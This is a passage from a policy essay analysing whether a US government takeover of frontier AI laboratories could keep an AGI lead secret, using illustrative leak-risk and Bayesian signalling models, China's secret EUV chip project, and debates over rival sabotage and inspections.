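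By late November, Trump seemed more inclined to ally himself with the industry's leaders than to take over their companies. Mint's *The high political cost of Trump’s loyalty to Jensen Huang* lists his push to reinstate Huang as Nvidia's chief executive among several actions that allied him with AI executives, despite a backlash from voters. Aschenbrenner's earliest date for the project was late 2026, but the leading laboratories were still competitors then, and one had recently listed on the stock market.

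### Which leaks a takeover would stop

The survival formula gives a rough idea of how much a takeover would help. In the original example, each of five channels had an invented 3% chance a month of exposing the secret. A government in full control could close two of them, by replacing outside investors and by ending sales of the model's answers. Staff, spies and building sites would remain, and the chance of keeping the secret for a year would be

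S(12) = (0.97³)¹² = 0.97³⁶ ≈ 0.33

This is about twice the 16% for a private laboratory with all five channels open. The table also shows what happens if vetting and monitoring halve the monthly risk from staff and spies to 1.5% each, and if the government's own networks then add a monthly risk of 1%. These figures are also invented.

| Situation | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
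| Private laboratory, five channels | 40% | 16% | 3% |
| State control closes two channels | 58% | 33% | 11% |
| It also halves the risk from staff and spies | 69% | 48% | 23% |
| The government's own networks add 1% a month | 65% | 43% | 18% |

Even in the best row, secrecy has slightly less than a 50% chance of lasting a year, though the odds are better over the four to eight months of the current lead. The government could also stop researchers from publishing papers and advertising their work. The formula leaves this out because a private laboratory can already do it.

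Staff would remain a risk, even though the end of open hiring would stop researchers from taking the project's methods to a competitor by changing jobs. Harris and Harris describe the security they consider normal for a weapons project, including detailed questions about relatives and travel, continuous monitoring of communications, and inspection of staff's personal phones and laptops. Researchers who failed the checks or refused such conditions would leave with what they already knew.

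Hackers also breach government networks. Stone and Satter (2026), in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, reported on 27 November that intruders had got into a system that runs scores of military applications. The Air Force had discovered the breach only within the previous month or so, and five people had already talked to reporters about it. At least six other recent cyber incidents had affected federal bodies, including the FBI, the Treasury and at least two spy agencies. These cases make it hard to believe that moving a secret from a company to the state removes the risk from spies. They do not show that an AGI project's weights would be easy to steal, because the project would probably use better-isolated computers than Cloud One.

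A government takeover would do little to hide data centres. If the project used existing ones, satellite images would look the same as before, and rivals might not learn which model was using the chips. But Aschenbrenner expects a trillion-dollar cluster, which nobody could build unseen. Its power and cooling equipment would show how much compute it had, whoever owned it.

The government would also depend on foreign suppliers. Factories in Taiwan make and package most advanced AI chips, and Harris and Harris warn that American data centres rely on Chinese manufacturers for key components. Some of these components could contain hidden means of spying or sabotage. Moving the supply chain to the United States would take years, and until then the project would have to buy parts from companies that know what they shipped and how much.

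Independent rediscovery would also remain a risk. It doesn't reveal that a project exists, but it can make the project's methods useless as secrets, as Diffie and Hellman did to GCHQ. Observers can learn little about methods from a building site, so an estimate for secrecy of method can replace that channel with rediscovery. If rediscovery also has a 3% chance a month, the one-year figure stays at 33%. Taking laboratories out of the market could lower that chance a little, since fewer researchers outside the project would have the chips to test large ideas, but it would not affect laboratories in China.

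### Money, staff and speed

A state project would have to replace a great deal of private money. The government must pay fair value for property it takes, and Anthropic's share sale in November valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Adevărul. That would fund an Apollo-scale programme for 15 years at $100 billion a year, and it doesn't include the cost of additional chips. Contracting with the laboratory would cost less up front. But if the laboratory stopped selling its models, the government would have to cover revenue that was running at roughly $70 billion a year, as well as supply commitments of about $895 billion. Spending $100 billion a year in secret would also be difficult. Washington publishes its total intelligence budget, which has recently been a little over $100 billion, so hiding a project of that size there would nearly double the published figure.

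Losing foreign-born researchers could be worse than the cost. A senior researcher at a leading American laboratory told Harris and Harris that well over half of its researchers were born abroad and that a large share were Chinese nationals. The Harrises want stricter vetting but also want to keep this talent. They propose expanding a programme that lets foreign scientists work at American national laboratories. They also propose a faster kind of clearance, because professionals told them that the existing Top Secret process is too slow and misses useful information. Nationality would also be a poor basis for vetting. Of the two best-known Soviet sources at Los Alamos, Fuchs was born in Germany, but Hall was American.

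Security also slows the work itself. A simple model shows how much slowing a leader can afford. Let *L₀* be the lead in months, *a* the leader's pace and *r* the rival's, both as fractions of their pace before the takeover. After *t* months the lead is

L(t) = L₀ − (r − a)t

Suppose the lead is six months and secrecy cuts the leader's pace by a quarter (*a* = 0.75), while the rival keeps its pace (*r* = 1). The lead shrinks by a quarter of a month every month and is gone after two years. If losing leaks and distillation also cut the rival's pace by a quarter, the lead would stay at six months. Secrecy therefore lengthens a lead only if it slows the rival more than the leader. Harris and Harris accept the trade-off and write that falling behind China because of excessive security is just as bad as falling behind because of poor security. They suggest better tools to make secure work less burdensome.

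Reorganising would also take time. Aschenbrenner himself expects the government to start late and handle the project clumsily. He notes that Szilard thought official slowness had delayed the atomic bomb by at least a year. A delay that long would use up the current lead in AI.

### China's hidden chip machine

China's recent attempt to build an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in secret gives some idea of how well state control can hide a large technical project today. These machines use very short-wavelength light to print the tiny circuits on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, at around $250 million each, and under American pressure it has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) revealed that Chinese engineers had built a working prototype in a high-security laboratory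 in Shenzhen.

The prototype, which engineers finished in early 2025, was the product of a six-year government effort. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and could generate the light, but it had not yet made a working chip. Former ASML engineers had helped copy the company's design. Two people familiar with the project said the government wanted working chips by 2028, but that those close to the work thought 2030 was more realistic.

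The security measures went well beyond those at American laboratories. Recruits received identity cards with false names and had to use those names with one another, even when they recognised former colleagues. Managers told them that nobody outside the project could know what they were building or that they were there. Intermediary companies sometimes hid who was buying the parts. Huawei, which coordinates much of the work, kept its teams apart, often had staff sleep on site during the week and restricted phone use on the most sensitive tasks.

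Much of the surrounding activity was still public. China had announced its goal of making its own chips, and government documents advertised signing bonuses for experts from abroad. A research institute that worked on the optics offered "uncapped" salaries on its website in March 2025. A team led by ASML's former head of light-source technology filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. These clues showed that China was working on EUV, but not that it had a functioning machine. In April 2025, when the prototype was already working, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

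The prototype became public because insiders talked to Reuters. Two people described it and several others supplied further details, all anonymously. The project had no customers and no need to publish a prospectus, and the prototype fitted into one building. But thousands of engineers at companies and research institutes across China worked on the wider effort, and despite the false names and isolated teams, a handful of people explained what the project had built, how it worked and when it might be ready.

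The dates allow a rough check on the formula's invented risks. If secrecy had a 50% chance of lasting the roughly ten months between the first working prototype and the Reuters report, the total risk of exposure was about 6.7% a month. If it had a 50% chance of lasting all six years of the effort, the risk was about 1% a month. The three channels left open in the example of a state takeover add up to 8.7% a month, so that example may overstate the risk for a well-guarded state project. But this is a single case, known only because the secret got out. The dates also don't show when foreign intelligence agencies first heard of the machine.

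An American AI project would be harder to hide than the Chinese prototype. Training a frontier model takes far more space than one factory floor, and researchers in the United States have more freedom to resign, sue or talk to the press than engineers in a guarded compound in Shenzhen. The Chinese prototype also lagged behind ASML's machines, so a rival that learned of it got a warning but little worth copying. Reuters reported in July 2026 that the prototype was still years from production.

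## What a government takeover would tell rivals

The American government could hardly take over a laboratory in secret, because it would have to deal with shareholders, customers and thousands of employees. Rivals would want to know why it had acted. One possible reason is that officials think the laboratory is near a decisive capability, meaning AI that would give its owner a military advantage other states could not counter. The takeover might then reveal the level of the lead just as the government began trying to hide it.

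### How far a takeover should change a rival's mind

A takeover tells a rival more if it would have been unlikely otherwise. Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 10% chance that the American leader is near a decisive capability. It expects Washington to take over the laboratory with a probability of 60% if so and 10% if not. Out of 100 such situations, the capability is near in ten, and Washington takes over in six of those. It is not near in the other 90, and Washington takes over in nine of those. There are therefore 15 takeovers, and the capability is near in six of them, so a rival that sees a takeover should raise its belief from 10% to 40%:

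P(near | takeover) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.40

Gradual control is much weaker evidence that the capability is near, because governments increase their control over important industries for many reasons. If the rival thinks there is a 60% chance of contracts, security rules and oversight when the capability is near and a 40% chance when it is not, seeing them should raise its estimate that the capability is near only from 10% to about 14% (6 in 42).

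All these probabilities are illustrative. How much a rival can learn from the event depends on how many times more likely it is when the capability is near, which is six times for the sudden takeover and 1.5 times for gradual control. It also depends on the rival's starting estimate, as the table shows.

| Belief beforehand | After a sudden takeover | After gradual control |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 1.5% |
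| 10% | 40% | 14% |
| 50% | 86% | 60% |
| 90% | 98% | 93% |

Small steps can add up. Five measures, each 1.5 times as likely when the capability is near, would raise a rival's belief that it is near from 10% to 46% if each were independent evidence. They rarely are independent, since one dispute or order tends to lead to the next. The rival also learns a little if the laboratory stays private. Using the numbers for a sudden takeover, the rival should then lower its belief from 10% to about 5%.

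The calculation leaves out other reasons for a takeover. After a serious accident, a rival might see a 40% chance of Washington stepping in even if no decisive capability were near, and a takeover would then be as weak a signal as gradual control. But an accident like the Hugging Face break-in also shows that the AI involved is very capable, so the rival might already think a decisive capability more likely before any takeover.

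Domestic politics could also lead to a takeover, for instance to protect people's jobs, as Ackerman wants, or to give the public a share of the industry's gains. A rival would learn little about any model from a takeover on those grounds. But a government that wanted to hide a breakthrough could give the same reasons, so a rival would not simply believe them.

A takeover might also reveal more about what Washington intends to build than about what it already has. Merging the leading laboratories and paying for a trillion-dollar cluster would show that it wanted a decisive capability, even if that capability were still years away.

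### Why a visible project might provoke an attack

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if rivals can spy on an American project to build superintelligence, they can use what they steal to keep pace, and if they cannot, they may attack the project before it succeeds. Rivals would have to attack early, because a superintelligence that gave a decisive advantage could by definition defeat the attack. They might use hacking, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and hope to keep the war limited. Tight security could make an attack easier by concentrating the work in a few places.

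Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have less reason to race. Rivals might think they could win, but only if the race were close, which would leave no time for caution. Or the project might stay secret, which Katzke and Futerman consider unlikely because rivals can watch its energy use, buildings, suppliers and researchers.

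People who want a race assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. The argument shows that, if both assumptions hold, racing is also dangerous. A private company on the verge of superintelligence would be just as threatening, but a takeover would make the threat easier for a rival to recognise.

Suppose that sabotage is certain to work and that, including the risk of war, it would be a quarter as bad for the rival as letting the leader win. Sabotage would then be worthwhile on average once the rival thought a decisive capability was more than 25% likely. In the illustrative calculation, a sudden takeover raises the rival's estimate above 25%, but gradual control does not.

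Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage to be the normal response to any state's bid for a monopoly on superintelligence. The sabotage could range from covertly spoiling training runs to physically attacking data centres. They warn that an American attempt at exclusive control could prompt fierce Chinese retaliation, possibly a cyberattack, according to a TechCrunch report on their paper carried by Slashdot as *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*.

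Their historical examples show that fear of a rival's weapon doesn't reliably lead to war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. But it did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Sabotage by hackers, however, would be cheaper and easier to deny than an air raid.

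A less violent possibility is that a takeover would persuade China to try harder. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, asked people during a two-week trip to China what might make Beijing treat AGI as a national priority. Most did not know, but one suggestion was a high-profile American state project, especially one that openly aimed at dominance. Todd concluded that a country trying to keep its lead might do better to say nothing, or would need much stricter export controls if it went ahead with such a project. A few private conversations are weak evidence of what China's leaders would do, but the effect could be large. In the previous section's example, secrecy cut the leader's pace by a quarter, and a six-month lead lasted two years. If the takeover also made the rival a quarter faster, the lead would last only one year.

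### Why rivals might stay calm

Rivals may already believe that the United States is near a decisive capability, in which case they would learn little from a takeover. If China's leaders were 90% sure of this, a takeover would raise that only to 98%. China began trying to build its own chip-making machines years before the congressional commission called for an American AGI programme. A commenter in the online discussion *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* quotes the physicist Steve Hsu, who found scientists and investors in Beijing quietly confident that American pressure could not stop China's rise, including in AI.

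But China's leaders probably do not think that an American breakthrough is imminent. In November 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in the Obsolete Newsletter's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the American commission had very little evidence of a Chinese race to AGI when it called for a Manhattan Project. The article's age makes it weak evidence about Beijing's views now. Chinese companies also often give away strong models, which fits a contest for customers and influence better than a race for one decisive system. If Beijing is not yet alarmed, a takeover could do a lot to alarm it.

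The Soviet case suggests that news of a project may not be enough to make a rival prioritize its own. Stalin had known of the Allied effort for years but made the bomb a high priority only after Hiroshima. Beijing might likewise wait to see what an American project could do, but China's leaders know that history and may not want to wait that long.

A rival might also doubt that any AI could be decisive. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to make nuclear weapons useless as a deterrent. A state planning to destroy all of a rival's missiles at once could never test the plan, and the rival could hide its weapons among decoys or find other ways to deliver them. If Fearon is right, nobody has a good reason to attack an AGI project. But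 Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe. A rival that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent might still strike first.

Mueller groups the ways to prevent an attack into protection, threats of retaliation, and reassurance. Protection can include concealing facilities, while reassurance can include letting rivals see what is happening, so a state would struggle to do both at the same site. Kreps thinks uncertainty is the greater danger, because states that cannot see what others are doing tend to prepare for the worst. She would let rivals follow the level of progress through published test results, compute use and model disclosures, but keep the methods secret. She also thinks AGI should arrive quickly to shorten the period of uncertainty. Miles Brundage considers the speed itself dangerous, and warns in the same book that companies cut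 corners on safety when they race.

Accepting limits can reassure a rival if a state near victory would be less likely to accept them. Suppose that, after a takeover, a government near a decisive capability would have a 10% chance of accepting inspections, because they might stop it from winning, and a government that was not near one would have a 50% chance. In the earlier example, a rival that saw both the takeover and the inspections would put the chance that the government was near a decisive capability at about 12%, instead of 40%. A promise that nobody could check would leave that estimate at 40%, because a government near victory would be just as likely to make the promise as one that was not.

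Katzke and Futerman think inspections would not have to be perfect, because states would much rather hold back together than race. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one that holds back gets 0. If *p* is the probability that the other state holds back, holding back is better when

10p > 2p + (1 − p)

which means *p* has to be above 1/9, or about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 points, *p* would have to be above 50%. A rival that thought after a takeover that Washington was 40% likely to be racing would still hold back in either case, though only narrowly in the second. The example leaves out a third choice, attacking, which is the one that Katzke and Futerman worry about most.

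Inspections also reveal more than whether a state is keeping an agreement. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this is the main reason arms-control agreements are rare. A separate state project might be easier to inspect than commercial AI, because inspectors could check one kind of site and leave ordinary data centres alone. But a government that built such a site for secrecy would have to let foreign inspectors see at least part of it.

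### How China read the American steps of 2026

China's public response to Washington's growing role in AI was mild. Four days after Trump announced the name "super intelligence" on 22 September, China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. The day after Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) covered it in one sentence, without comment.

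Chinese commentators disagreed about what the steps meant. Jiang Yuhao, a scholar writing in the journal *Cultural Aspect*, saw the new name as a relabelling that would not solve AI's economic problems. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), he argued that productivity had risen mainly among data-centre operators and software developers. A reader who agreed with Jiang might put the chance that America is near a decisive capability at 1%, and a sudden takeover would raise that estimate to only about 6%.

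Mei Yang (2026) took the change more seriously, in an article whose Chinese title means "From 'artificial intelligence' to 'super intelligence'". The subtitle describes the United States as turning AI into a project of national strategic competition. An editor's note links the new name and the White House's dealings with technology companies to a larger role for AI in American national strategy. Neither the title nor the note claims that an American laboratory has made a breakthrough, and a rival would expect strategic competition whether or not a decisive capability were near.

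The choice of Clayton, the intelligence chief, to lead the task force was ambiguous. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), an Arabic-language newspaper, interpreted it as a sign that the White House now treats AI as a strategic asset to protect from spies and use in defence. But Clayton had also been the country's chief market regulator, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. A national-security memorandum from June, also mentioned by Asharq Al-Awsat, is a better clue to a future state project. It called for high-security computing sites and for the military and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced AI faster. But a government that only wanted to use commercial models on secret data would be expected to call for the same measures.

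Beijing objected much more strongly to the November limits on renting advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed them, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Commerce Ministry also threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The chip rules immediately hurt Chinese companies, unlike a task force led by an intelligence chief.

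Official calm is weak evidence of what Beijing privately believes. When Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, Stalin showed little interest, although his spies had already told him about the bomb. In November 2026, Xi Jinping also had a reason to stay on good terms with Trump, because he hoped to stop further chip controls.

The two governments have begun talks that could eventually reassure both. In September they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (NDTV Profit, *China-US AI Talks*) and on a dialogue about AI, due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But within a week Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

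After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Xinhua's vaguer account said Xi had called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Even Bessent's version limits only how armies use AI, not how capable a model either country may build, and neither account mentions inspections. The agreement would do little to calm a rival that had just seen Washington take over a laboratory.

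### Would sudden silence tell rivals as much?

A government could try to avoid an announcement by gradually withdrawing a laboratory from public view. Its researchers would stop publishing and attending conferences, its shares would stop trading on the stock exchange, and some of its foreign staff would lose their visas. Rivals would look for such gaps, as Flyorov did in the physics journals.

Rivals would notice some gaps in publication quickly. If a laboratory publishes an average of ten papers a month at random times, it will publish three or fewer in only about one month in a hundred. A laboratory that averages one paper a month would have to publish nothing for three months before the probability of such a gap arising by chance fell to 5%. Both periods are shorter than the current American lead, but American laboratories already withhold many of their methods, so a drop in papers might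 instead reflect fiercer competition.

Delisting would be more conspicuous. A company that leaves an American exchange voluntarily has to announce its plan at least ten days before it files the delisting form, and Anthropic's shareholders would want to know why the company was leaving. A rival would learn even more from cancelled visas, because some of the people affected would probably go home, where they could describe which teams had closed to foreigners and when, even if they kept every technical secret.

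Each of these signs could have an innocent explanation, but together they would be hard to explain away. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance of a drop in papers if a decisive capability is near and a 20% chance if it is not. The drop alone would raise its belief that one is near from 10% to about 22%. If it puts the chances of papers, share trading and visas all stopping within a few months at 40% and 2% in those two cases, seeing all three stop would raise its belief from 10% to 69%. With these invented numbers, a takeover that Washington tried to hide would alarm a rival more than one it announced, because an announced takeover could be about jobs or safety.

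American analysts could face the same problem with China. At the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, leaders of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to stop publishing their models' weights, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). But Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exporting the most advanced models. If the laboratories suddenly stopped publishing weights, the reason might be a breakthrough, a trade dispute or a wish to charge customers.

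A government that wanted to avoid both an announcement and a conspicuous silence could keep the laboratory publicly traded and its products on sale, and move only a small team to secret work. Fifty researchers leaving a staff of several thousand would be hard to notice, unless they were the company's best-known scientists.
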